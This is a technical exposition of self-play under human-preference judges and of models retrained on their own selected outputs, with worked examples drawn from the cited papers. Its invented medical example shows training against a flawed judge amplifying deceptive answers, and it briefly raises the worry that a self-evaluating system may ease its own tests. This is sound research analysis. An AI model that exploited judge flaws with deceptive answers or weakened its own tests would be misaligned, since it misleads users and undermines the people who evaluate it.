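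## Theory: self-play judged by human preferences

When a judge picks the winners, training has no fixed distribution to imitate, so where it settles depends on the judge's preferences. In theory, with a KL penalty, the policy that self-play aims for is better than the starting policy by the judge's standard whenever the two differ. Without the penalty, self-play can reduce variety. If people split 60 to 40 between two answers, the policy it aims for gives the smaller group's answer no probability.

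### The preference game

For a given prompt, the *preference matrix* lists the share of people who prefer response $y$ to response $y'$, written $P(y \succ y')$, for every pair of possible responses. The two entries for a pair add up to 1, and a response compared with itself gets one half. Unlike a set of reward scores, the matrix can represent cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In practice, the entries are a trained preference model's estimates of these shares.

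The matrix defines a game between two policies. Each draws a response, and the first policy wins with the probability in the matrix. Its average win rate is

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \sum_{y,\,y'} \pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,P(y \succ y')$$

A *Nash policy* is one whose worst win rate against any opponent is as high as possible. Both players use the same matrix, so neither can guarantee a win rate above half, and a Nash policy guarantees exactly half. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Dudík and colleagues on choosing among options by comparing two at a time. Researchers in that field call such a policy a *von Neumann winner*. In 2023, Munos and colleagues applied the idea to language models as *Nash learning from human feedback*.

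No policy beats a Nash policy more than half the time, so even the best demonstrator can't, as long as the game includes the responses that the demonstrator writes. The game used in training leaves out answers that the model never produces, so this guarantee doesn't cover them.

### One round of self-play

The algorithm of Wu and colleagues approximates a simple rule:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)}$$

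Here $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ is the win rate of response $y$ against the current policy $\pi_t$, and $\eta$ is the step size. This is the KL formula from the first section, with the win rate as the reward and $\pi_t$ as the reference. Game theorists call it the multiplicative weights update.

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the model starts by giving each answer half the time. A wins 55% of its comparisons against this policy (half are against A itself, at 50%, and half are against B, at 60%), and B wins 45%. With $\eta = 1$, A's share rises to 52.5%. As A becomes more common, both answers win less often, but the gap between their win rates stays at 10 points, so A's odds grow by the same factor every round. The policy reaches about 60/40 after four rounds and 73/27 after ten. If training continues, it approaches 100/0, because the answer most people prefer always has the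 higher win rate.

The original reference policy affects only where this process starts. After enough rounds, a model that began at 99/1 in favour of B would also give A almost every time.

### Where the regularised game settles

A KL penalty changes the equilibrium that self-play is meant to reach. In the regularised game, each player's payoff is its win rate, minus $\tau$ times its own KL divergence from the reference policy, plus $\tau$ times its opponent's. *RSPO* proves that this game has exactly one equilibrium.

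To find it, hold the opponent fixed at $\pi'$. The opponent's penalty is then a constant, and the player faces the familiar trade-off between an average reward and a KL penalty, with $P(y \succ \pi')$ as the reward. The best reply is therefore proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi')/\tau}$. At the equilibrium both players use the same policy, and each is a best reply to the other, so

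$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau}$$

The policy appears on both sides, so this is a condition the policy must satisfy rather than a formula to evaluate once. Even so, it is enough to answer both parts of the question about exceeding the demonstrations.

The equilibrium policy scores at least one half against every opponent. One possible opponent is the reference policy, which pays no penalty because it has not moved. Substituting it gives

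$$P(\pi \succ \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} + \tau\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If supervised fine-tuning matches the demonstrations exactly, then $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the demonstration distribution, and the trained policy beats it more than half the time unless the two are identical. SPIN's fixed point equals the demonstration distribution, so it can only tie with it.

The limits come from the same formula. As in reward-based training, a response with zero probability stays at zero. Because a win rate lies between 0 and 1, no response, or type of response, can become more than $e^{1/\tau}$ times as common as it was. At $\tau = 0.1$ that is about 22,000 times, so an answer that the reference policy gives once in a billion tries remains negligible however much people would like it. The inequality guarantees more wins only under the judge that supplied the win rates.

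For example, the judge in the invented medical case from the first section scored deceptive answers 8, plain ones 7, dialect ones 6 and vague ones 4. The Bradley–Terry formula turns these scores into win probabilities, and the two kinds of equilibrium follow.

| Type of answer | Demonstrations | Regularised Nash, $\tau = 0.1$ | Nash without a penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain and sound | 60% | 74% | 0% |
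| Vague | 30% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Sound, in a minority dialect | 8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Persuasive but deceptive | 2% | 24% | 100% |
| *Win rate against the demonstrations* | *50%* | *68%* | *81%* |

Without a penalty, deceptive answers, the rarest behaviour in the data, take over completely because this judge usually prefers them to each of the other behaviours. The resulting policy wins 81% of its comparisons with the demonstrations, but the more careful reader imagined earlier would score every one of its answers 0. With the penalty, deceptive answers still become twelve times as common, but most of the policy's answers remain sound.

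### An opinion split 60 to 40

The medical judge was wrong about deception, but matters of taste or opinion may have no right answer. The question there is how much of the spread of opinion survives training. The table again uses answers A and B, with a reference policy that gives each half the time. For reward-based training, $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, written as $1/\eta$ in the first section.

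| Training | Answer A (60% prefer it) | Answer B (40% prefer it) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model, $\beta = 1$ | 60% | 40% |
| Reward model, $\beta = 0.1$ | 98% | 2% |
| Nash without a penalty | 100% | 0% |
| Regularised Nash, $\tau = 1$ | 52% | 48% |
| Regularised Nash, $\tau = 0.1$ | 73% | 27% |
| Regularised Nash, $\tau = 0.01$ | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits the 60/40 split scores A higher by 0.41. At $\beta = 1$, this gap multiplies A's odds by 1.5, which gives 60/40. At $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. In the preference game, the corresponding gap is the 10-point difference in win rates, which multiplies A's odds by 2.7 at $\tau = 0.1$.

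Reward gaps and win-rate gaps are in different units, so equal penalty weights don't mean equally strong ties to the reference policy. The two rows at 0.1 therefore don't show that the game protects minorities better. A developer who wanted 60/40 from the regularised game could set $\tau$ to about 0.25. But that setting would turn a 90/10 split of opinion into 83/17, so no single value reproduces every split.

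### Preference collapse and preference matching

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) named the bottom end of this scale *preference collapse*, where a policy almost never produces the responses that a minority prefers. They mainly argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-based training in the table, distorts the spread of opinion even when the reward model is perfect.

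The 60/40 result at $\beta = 1$ depended on the even reference policy. If the reference policy had given A 90% of the time, the result would have been 93/7. At 10%, it would have been 14/86, with the minority answer far ahead. Training multiplies the reference policy's odds by the reward model's odds, so any initial imbalance carries through to the result. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with another divergence from the same mathematical family doesn't remove the bias. Stopping training early reduces it, but the policy that training converges toward is still biased.

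Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided real reference policies are by drawing pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and comparing the probabilities of the two texts in each pair. One text often had close to 100% of the pair's total probability, while the reward models' preferences between the same texts were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is responsible, since a text's probability falls roughly exponentially with its length. If they are right, the measurement overstates how much the models neglect some opinions. A model could write long and short replies equally often and still give any particular long reply a tiny probability, because there are so many long replies.

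Their proposed cure starts from the target. They want a policy proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which gives 60/40 in the example whatever the reference policy was, and they ask which penalty or bonus $R(\pi(y))$ would make that policy the best one. At an optimum, a small shift of probability from one response to another must gain nothing, so $r + R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi)$ has to be the same for every response. On the target policy, $r$ equals $\log \pi$ plus a constant. Putting this in leaves a differential equation, and its solution is $R(\pi) = -\log \pi$, apart from terms that make no difference to the optimum. Training should therefore maximise

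$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y) - \log \pi(y)\big]$$

The average of the second term is the *entropy* of the policy, a standard measure of spread. Reinforcement-learning researchers had already used entropy bonuses with an adjustable weight. Xiao and colleagues derive a weight of exactly 1 and call the result *preference-matching* regularisation.

Applied directly, it produced gibberish. OPT-1.3B's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, was 2,344, against about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the number of possible texts is a likely cause. Nearly all strings of tokens are meaningless, and even if each has a low reward, together they can outweigh the sensible ones. For the same reason, a target proportional to $e^{r(y)}$ for each *text* gives an opinion more weight the more ways there are to phrase it.

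Their working version applies the entropy bonus only to responses whose probability under the reference policy is above a threshold, and keeps a KL penalty for the rest. They tested it with a dataset of 112,000 training examples about helpful and harmless replies. They measured success by the KL divergence between the policy's relative preference within a pair of texts and the reward model's. This fell by 29% for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and by 41% for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68.

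The remaining mismatch is large. A policy would score 1.57 if it always gave a response that the reward model preferred only 21% of the time. In the Llama-2 comparison, perplexity also rose from 4.8 to 5.6 and the average reply grew from 108 tokens to 254. Although the method is built on an entropy bonus, the entropy of the responses was lower than after ordinary RLHF in every setting they report for either model. They suggest that the threshold concentrates the policy on responses that were already probable. So the experiments support the claim that the method brings a policy closer to its reward model's preferences, but not that it makes the output more varied.

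Matching preferences is also not always desirable. Xiao and colleagues call for it only on prompts with no single correct answer. If 40% of people prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, a preference-matching policy gives that wrong answer 40% of the time, when following the majority could have improved on the demonstrations.

### When the Nash policy mixes

With two answers and no penalty, the Nash policy always picks the one the majority prefers. With three, there may be no answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, a kind of loop that the mathematician Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. A policy that always gave A would lose two thirds of its comparisons to one that always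 gave C, and policies that always gave B or C could be beaten by the same margin. The only Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time, and every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons against that policy.

No reward model can express such a loop. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that, when no pair is exactly tied, some set of scores ranks every pair as the majority does if and only if the preferences contain no loop.

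They also work out when the Nash policy is a mixture, in the limit where the KL penalty vanishes. A *Condorcet winner* is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. If there is one, the Nash policy always gives it, because any policy that sometimes gave another response would lose to it more than half the time. If there isn't one, every response loses to some other, so the Nash policy can't always give the same one and must mix at least three. A loop in the preferences doesn't by itself make the Nash policy a mixture. In one of their examples, three responses form a loop but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the Nash policy gives the fourth every time.

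When preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest score is always a Condorcet winner, and Liu and colleagues prove that fully optimised RLHF and the preference game both collapse to it. For the general case they use the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight. Each person builds a ranking by drawing a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. With a fixed panel of at least three people and weights within fixed bounds, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of responses grows. For a panel of three, the chance is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about ten times less likely. For a large panel, it is almost inversely proportional to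 the number itself. Liu and colleagues conclude that the preference game will usually preserve some diversity.

This conclusion depends heavily on holding the panel fixed while the list of responses grows. In the Luce model, the chance that a person ranks one response above another is the first weight divided by the sum of the two, as in the Bradley–Terry model. So if the matrix recorded the preferences of the whole population, the response with the highest weight would beat all the others, and the Nash policy would collapse to it. The loops come from sampling error in a small panel. Suppose one response has twice the weight of every other. Two thirds of the population prefer it to any given rival, but there is a 26% chance that a majority of a three-person panel will prefer the rival, and among hundreds of rivals some will win such a majority. This happens less often with larger panels.

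Human populations may have preference loops, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence of them in real data. When they randomly draw the share of people who hold each of the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the draws produce a loop. But a preference model trained on many thousands of judgments is meant to estimate what people in general prefer, and under the Luce model there is no reason to expect loops in those preferences.

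### Why a mixture is not proportional representation

Even when the Nash policy does mix, its proportions don't follow the sizes of the groups. Suppose 45% of people hold the first ranking from the loop (A, B, C), 30% the second (B, C, A) and 25% the third (C, A, B). The majority preferences still form a cycle, with 70% preferring A to B, 75% B to C, and 55% C to A.

| Answer | People who rank it first | Share under the Nash policy |
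| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 45% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 10% |
| C | 25% | 40% |

The smallest group sees its favourite four times as often as the middle group does. In a three-way loop, each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets a small share because C beats A only narrowly, with 55%. The mixture makes the policy hard to beat, but it reflects which answers beat which, regardless of how many people each answer satisfies.

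Liu and colleagues prove that a Nash policy never gives a response from outside the *Smith set*, however many people like that response best. The Smith set, a term from social choice theory, is the smallest group of options whose members all beat every option outside it. A Nash policy can also leave out a response inside the set. In another of their examples, four responses beat one another in a loop, so all four belong to the set. The fourth beats the first by two to one but loses to the second and third, and the only Nash policy gives the first three a probability of one third each and the fourth zero.

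Majority rule can also reject a response that nobody ranks last. Liu and colleagues imagine five people ranking three responses, A, B and C. Two people rank them A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by three votes to two, so the preference game collapses to C. RLHF collapses to A, which has the better average rank. Liu and colleagues count this against RLHF. But two of the five people rank C last and nobody ranks A last, so it isn't obvious that C is the fairer choice.

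### No payoff function fixes the proportions

The trouble may lie in using the raw win probability as the payoff. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines games whose payoff is instead $\Psi(P(y \succ y'))$, for any function $\Psi$. Such a game selects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists if and only if $\Psi(t) < \Psi(1/2)$ for every $t < 1/2$ and $\Psi(t) \geq \Psi(1/2)$ for every $t > 1/2$. If $\Psi$ is continuous at $1/2$, keeping the policy inside the Smith set also requires $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(1/2)$ for every $t$.

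These conditions are mild. A preference model can misjudge the size of every majority and still lead to the right Condorcet winner, provided it assigns a probability of one half when a response is compared with itself and never gets the direction of a majority wrong. The second condition is easier to violate than it looks, because it requires the model's probabilities for "A beats B" and "B beats A" to add up to 1, and Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee this.

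Self-play generally cannot produce a policy that gives responses in proportion to human preferences. Under Bradley–Terry preferences there is always a Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each alternative, so every payoff that respects majorities leads to that single response. Shi and colleagues also consider payoffs that don't respect majorities. They fix a target policy that gives every response some probability, and allow the payoff for a pair to be any smooth function of the ratio of the two target probabilities, since only that ratio can be inferred from pairwise comparisons under Bradley–Terry. They also require the payoff to be constant when a response is compared with itself. No such payoff makes the target the only Nash policy for every possible target. A payoff that depends on the total number of possible responses can do this, but for a language model that number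 is extremely large and unknown.

The theorem concerns games without a penalty or bonus, so it doesn't contradict the result of Xiao and colleagues. If the payoff is $\log(P/(1-P))$, which under Bradley–Terry is the difference in reward, and each player gets an entropy bonus with weight 1, each player's best policy is proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which preserves the 60/40 split. The proportions have to come from the regulariser, because the payoff alone favours putting all probability on the highest-reward response.

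### A reply on behalf of minorities

All these results take the preference matrix as given, but the matrix doesn't show how preferences differ from person to person. An entry of 60% could mean that six people in ten always want A and the other four always want B, or that everyone slightly prefers A and chooses it 60% of the time. Always giving A would let down four people in ten in the first case and almost nobody in the second.

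Chakraborty and colleagues responded in 2024 with MaxMin-RLHF, which Shi and colleagues describe as using a mixture model to account for the opinions of minority groups. It learns a separate reward function for each group it detects in the data, then trains the policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. If one group prefers answer A and the other prefers answer B equally strongly, the best policy under this rule gives each answer half the time.

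It would do the same if the groups made up 98% and 2% of the population. Like majority rule, then, it does not represent groups in proportion to their size, but its error favours small groups. That is attractive when the 2% speak a minority dialect. But the rule gives the same protection to a 2% who reward flattery or deception, which is dangerous, so someone still has to decide which groups deserve a guarantee.

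### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

A Nash policy matters in practice only if training reaches it. For the multiplicative update without a penalty, the standard guarantee applies to the average iterate, which is the average of the policies from every round. A policy always wins exactly half its games against itself. The theory of multiplicative weights shows that, with a suitable step size, no single response could have won much more than half against the same sequence of policies. A response's average win rate against that sequence equals its win rate against the average policy, so no response beats the average policy by more than a small margin, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds.

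The last iterate can move the other way. In the symmetric three-way loop, let $\pi^*$ be the Nash policy that gives each answer a third. The change in its KL divergence from the current policy over one exact update is

$$\text{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{t+1}) - \text{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t) = \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\big[e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}\big] - \frac{\eta}{2}$$

The win rates in the exponent average one half, and the logarithm of an average of exponentials is larger than the average exponent unless all the exponents are equal. The right-hand side is therefore positive, and every round takes the policy further from equilibrium. If the policy starts at 50% A, 25% B and 25% C and takes large steps with $\eta = 6$, C's share climbs to 32%, 42% and 53% over three rounds because C beats A, whose share falls to 32%. In the fourth round B, which beats C, begins to recover. The policy spirals outwards,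 and smaller steps slow the spiral but do not reverse it. A developer who stops at an arbitrary moment therefore deploys whichever answer happens to be ahead.

A KL penalty in each update pulls the policy back towards a fixed reference policy, which is enough to stop the spiral. *RSPO* proves that the last iterate of exact updates converges to the equilibrium of the regularised game if the step size is at most $\tau$ and the regulariser is sufficiently curved. Earlier methods, including Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD, had similar guarantees but depended on the specific form of the KL divergence, and Nash-MD had to sample opponents from a blend of the current and reference policies. *RSPO* adds the regulariser as a separate term in the loss, so developers can also try the KL divergence in the opposite direction or a $\chi^2$ divergence.

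Its experiments also include nine rounds of the algorithm of Wu and colleagues on Mistral-7B without a penalty. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 26% to 29% by the third round, then fell to 23% by the eighth. Average response length nearly doubled over the nine rounds. With a tuned combination of two KL penalties, the win rate after three rounds was 35%, and answers to the same prompt overlapped less. The paper attributes the decline to over-optimisation of PairRM, the small preference model used as the judge. The experiments don't isolate that cause, but the decline is consistent with the theory, which guarantees a higher win rate only according to the judge used in training.

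Convergence proofs of this kind usually treat the policy as a table of probabilities that training can adjust one by one. In a neural network, changing the parameters to favour one response also changes the probabilities of others. Tiapkin and colleagues study this more realistic case. Their basic algorithm samples two responses from the current model, has the judge pick a winner, and takes a gradient step. They prove that its last iterate converges if the KL penalty is strong enough relative to how sharply the policy changes with its parameters. With a weaker penalty, the proof no longer applies and training may be unstable, because each step also changes the opponent, which is the model itself.

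Their remedy is a *proximal-point* method, which adds a second KL penalty for moving away from a recent version of the model, the second anchor. Training approximately solves this more stable game, makes the solution the new second anchor, and repeats. The second penalty is zero once the policy stops moving, so the method settles at the same regularised equilibrium as before, but without needing the condition on the first penalty. The practical version, Nash Prox, uses a running average of the model's past parameters as the second anchor.

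The proofs still assume that the gradient is large whenever the policy is far from its best reply. Tiapkin and colleagues verify this for simple policies with one adjustable number per response and for a class of well-behaved parameterisations. A large language model may not belong to either group. A second anchor also can't improve the policy that the method converges to. With the judge from the medical example and $\tau = 0.1$, a method that converged perfectly would still give deceptive answers 24% of the time.

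## Theory: models retrained on their own selected outputs

A developer can use a judge's verdicts without setting up a game between policies. In *curated retraining*, the model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge picks the good ones, and supervised fine-tuning on those picks produces the next model. The fine-tuning uses no scores or rejected responses, yet repeated rounds can change a model as much as reward-based training does. The direction of the change depends on who picks the responses. Without any selection, the model stays as it is. If the model picks its own responses, it moves toward what it already rates highly. If an outside judge has even a slight preference, the model eventually produces only the preferred kind of output, unless each round also includes reference data.

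### Training on everything the model writes

Suppose a model with policy $\pi$ writes an unlimited number of responses and its successor $\pi'$ trains on all of them. The successor's average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[-\log \pi'(y)] = H(\pi) + \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi')$$

The first term is the entropy of the old policy, which the successor can't change. The second is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. With a finite sample, the copy also has random errors, which reduce variety over many rounds but don't favor better answers.

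Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, build a much larger argument on this result. They point out that retraining a model on its own outputs provides plenty of new text but no standard for preferring the new model to the old one. If the same model also evaluates the outputs, it may become more consistent with itself without becoming more competent. They conclude that self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis".

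They illustrate the argument with an experiment on 48 hidden rules, each of which generates a string of bits. A search program received the first eight bits, inferred a rule, and then received one more bit in each of 14 cycles. When the extra bits came from the program's own current guess at the rule, it predicted 53.8% of a later stretch correctly, little better than chance. When they came from the true rule at random positions, accuracy reached 99.0%, and when the program could select the positions where its predictions were least certain, accuracy reached 100%. In all three conditions, the program's guess matched every bit it had accepted, so this agreement was not evidence of progress. However, the true rule supplied correct answers. A proof checker provides much less information, since it only accepts or rejects what the model proposes, and the experiment doesn't measure how much that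 feedback would help.

Zenil and colleagues' conclusion about self-improvement applies only to closed loops, from which they expressly exclude any system with fixed game rules, a proof checker, a performance measurement or access to experiments. They define symbolic model synthesis as building explicit structures, such as programs, equations or proofs, and testing them against something the system doesn't control, so a language model that writes code and runs it against a trusted test qualifies. They describe the frontier systems Fable and Astra as already incorporating model synthesis. The copying result therefore gives no reason to expect systems with these tools to stop improving. The paper's measurements on 26 language models don't either, because they test how the models predict sequences of digits, and none of those models went through a loop of self-training.

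Zenil and colleagues also raise a harder worry about open-ended improvement. A system that increasingly evaluates itself may make the tests easier instead of getting better at them. That risk is real, but this claim is separate from the copying result and would need its own evidence.

Selection breaks the copying result because it changes what the successor imitates. If a filter keeps response $y$ with probability $w(y)$, then with unlimited data the best successor is

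$$\pi'(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\, w(y)}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]}$$

Even a low sampling temperature has this kind of effect, so a developer who generates training data at a temperature of 0.7 is already selecting outputs.

### The model as its own judge

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) defines sharpening as any process that moves a model toward responses with a high *self-reward*, a score that depends on nothing outside the model. The score can be a grade the model writes, as in the self-rewarding models of Yuan and colleagues, but the theorems use the simplest candidate, the log probability of the whole response.

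A model can't gain information by consulting itself, but Huang and colleagues argue that retraining it on its own selected outputs could still help, because the model may already contain a good response that is hard to find. Checking the probability of a given response is quick, but finding the most probable one is, in the worst case, as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, can miss it. Suppose a model begins with "Yes" 60% of the time and then continues in one of three equally likely ways, and begins with "No" 40% of the time and always continues the same way. Greedy decoding produces a "Yes" response with a probability of 20%, although the "No" response has a probability of 40%.

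The same example shows a weakness of this self-reward. The answer in the single most probable text is "No", but the model answers "Yes" more often. Voting on the final answer and maximising the probability of the text can therefore give different answers.

Huang and colleagues call a model sharpened if, on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts, it gives the original model's most probable response at least $1-\delta$ of the time. Getting above one half is enough in practice, because greedy decoding is then certain to find that response. How many samples this takes depends mainly on *coverage*, the average over prompts of

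$$\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x)\,|\,x)}$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the most probable response to prompt $x$. If that response has a probability of one half on one prompt and one in a thousand on another, the average is 501, so a few prompts with no clear favourite can dominate the cost.

Their lower bound applies to methods that can only draw responses from the model and see their probabilities. For some families of models, the number of samples any such method needs grows in proportion to the coverage figure and, apart from a logarithmic factor, to $1/\epsilon^2$. A simple method comes close to this limit by drawing $N$ responses to each prompt, keeping the most probable one and fine-tuning on the results, with $N$ roughly equal to the coverage figure divided by $\epsilon$. Choosing $N$ separately for each prompt reduces the $1/\epsilon^2$ factor to $1/\epsilon$. For some families of models,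 reinforcement learning with a bonus for trying unusual responses can avoid the dependence on coverage. In the clearest example, though, anyone who knew the model's parameters could sharpen it just by rescaling them.

These theorems show when training reaches the model's most probable response, but only experiments can show whether that response is any good. Huang and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 or earlier on six sets of questions, mostly in mathematics, science and logic. For each question they drew 50 responses and kept the most probable. This method beat ordinary sampling at temperature 1 for every combination of model and task. Results against greedy decoding were mixed, although every model gained on at least one task. Correct responses tended to be more probable than wrong ones throughout.

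The self-reward failed in two ways. When the model was weak at the task, as Llama-3.2-3B sometimes was, its probabilities were a poor measure of response quality. And because shorter texts have higher probabilities, the method sometimes picked responses that skipped the reasoning, which hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct on primary-school word problems. Dividing the log probability by the length, or taking a majority vote on the final answer, generally gave larger gains.

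Fine-tuning on the selected outputs transferred some of this gain to the model itself. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by a relative 19% on competition mathematics, 12% on logic questions and 2% on word problems. Mistral-7B's rose by a relative 9% on competition mathematics, with an uncertainty of nearly 6. Huang and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, which makes the method look better. Still, the selection used no outside judge, so a loop without new information can raise accuracy to some extent. The imitation argument of Zenil and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because the successor no longer copies everything the model writes.

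### When judging is easier than writing

The general condition for a gain follows from the selection formula. Let $u(y)$ be the true quality of a response. For a single prompt, selection changes average quality by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[u] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u] = \frac{\text{Cov}_\pi(w, u)}{\mathbb{E}_\pi[w]}$$

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this difference, averaged over prompts, the *generation–verification gap*. It is positive when the filter tends to keep better responses, and zero when the model's responses are all equally good or the filter can't tell them apart. The model keeps the gain only if fine-tuning reproduces the filtered distribution closely enough.

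Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time and, when judging its own answers, accepts 80% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it accepts 32 correct and 30 wrong ones, so accuracy after filtering is 52% and the gap is 12 points. Filtering raises accuracy as long as the judge accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, even if it makes many mistakes.

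The effect of further rounds depends on whether the judge's errors are random or consistent. If they are independent each time, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of 1.6 every round and accuracy approaches 100%. If the judge makes the same mistakes every time, every response that passes the first round also passes the second. The gap then drops to zero, accuracy stays at 52%, and the model never recovers the fifth of correct answers that the judge wrongly rejected.

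Song and colleagues found something close to the second case. They ran repeated rounds on primary-school word problems with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap fell nearly to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar pace for every size. They prefer the gap to comparing accuracy before and after because part of the first round's rise in accuracy came from learning to put the answer in the required format.

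They also tracked the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Over the rounds, this chance rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, so the models had become more reliable but had lost some correct answers that they used to find occasionally. Song and colleagues suggest that the models couldn't recognise rare correct answers. Self-judging led to this loss even though each answer was either right or wrong.

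The size of the gap varied greatly with the task. On 3,610 factual questions, Qwen-2 models gained less than one point, although the largest answered 41% correctly. A model that has never learned a fact can't check it any better than it can state it. On small sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 9% at first and 26% after filtering. The smaller models gained nothing, apparently because they couldn't reliably check a completed grid, even though this is easy in principle.

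How the model was asked for a verdict also mattered. When the method used the probability of the word "Correct", no gap remained after one round. The gap lasted longer when the model wrote a yes-or-no verdict with reasons. Verdicts from different methods agreed only loosely, so keeping only responses that passed several of them often helped. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model, three filters together gave a gap of 3.7 points on the word problems, against 2.5 for the best single filter. With scores based on written reasoning, larger models closed a larger share of the distance to perfect accuracy.

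Stronger judges also widened the gap when Song and colleagues used one model to judge another. But a different model is not necessarily an independent judge. In Zenil and colleagues' digit-prediction tests, deviations from the reference predictor were more correlated between models from the same family (0.47) than between models from different families (0.29). Zenil and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing an earlier result, so it is only suggestive.

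### An outside chooser

The image generator Midjourney shows users four images for each prompt, and they can ask for a larger version of the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB includes images picked this way, and later models can train on them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when this cycle repeats.

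In their model, a chooser sees $K$ outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. With $K = 2$ this is the Bradley–Terry formula. The next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \pi_t(y)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\, e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} e^{r(y_i)}}\right]$$

where the average is over the $K-1$ competing outputs, also drawn from $\pi_t$. The fraction can't exceed $K$, so with four images on offer no kind of image can become more than four times as common in one round.

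When $K$ is very large, the sum in the denominator settles down to $K$ times the average of $e^r$, and the update becomes $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{r(y)}$. After $t$ rounds the exponents have added up:

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{t\, r(y)}$$

This is the solution of reward-based training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta = 1/t$. Fifty rounds of people picking their favourite outputs and the model imitating them give the same policy as one full run of reward training with $\beta = 0.02$, without anyone building a reward model or measuring a divergence. Each extra round weakens the effective penalty for moving away from the starting model. The invented medical example from the first section, in which deceptive answers grew from 2% to 64% in four rounds, is an example of this process.

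The reward keeps rising as long as it varies. In the large-$K$ limit, the average of $e^r$ after one round is the old average of $e^{2r}$ divided by the old average of $e^r$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{t+1}}[e^r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^r] + \frac{\text{Var}_{\pi_t}[e^r]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[e^r]}$$

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any $K$, the increase is at least $\frac{K-1}{K}\,\text{Var}_{\pi_t}[e^r]\,/\,e^{r_*}$, where $r_*$ is the highest reward that the starting model can reach. The average can't exceed $e^{r_*}$, so the increases must shrink to zero, which requires the variance to go to zero too. Their proof concerns $e^r$, but the average of $r$ also rises, because an output with a higher reward always gains probability relative to one with a lower reward.

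If the starting model gives top-reward outputs some probability, the loop ends with only those outputs, in their original proportions to one another. The final model's outputs therefore all score as high, by the chooser's standard, as the best output the first model could produce. That score can be far above the average demonstration's, and above every demonstrator's average, but the loop never creates an output that the first model couldn't have written.

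Even a slight preference is enough. Suppose outputs come in two types whose rewards differ by 0.1, so the chooser prefers the better type in 52.5% of direct comparisons. The table shows the large-$K$ limit for three starting points.

| Rounds | Favoured type, starting at 50% | Favoured type, starting at 10% | Disfavoured type, starting at 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 73% | 23% | 3.9% |
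| 22 | 90% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 94% | 0.07% |

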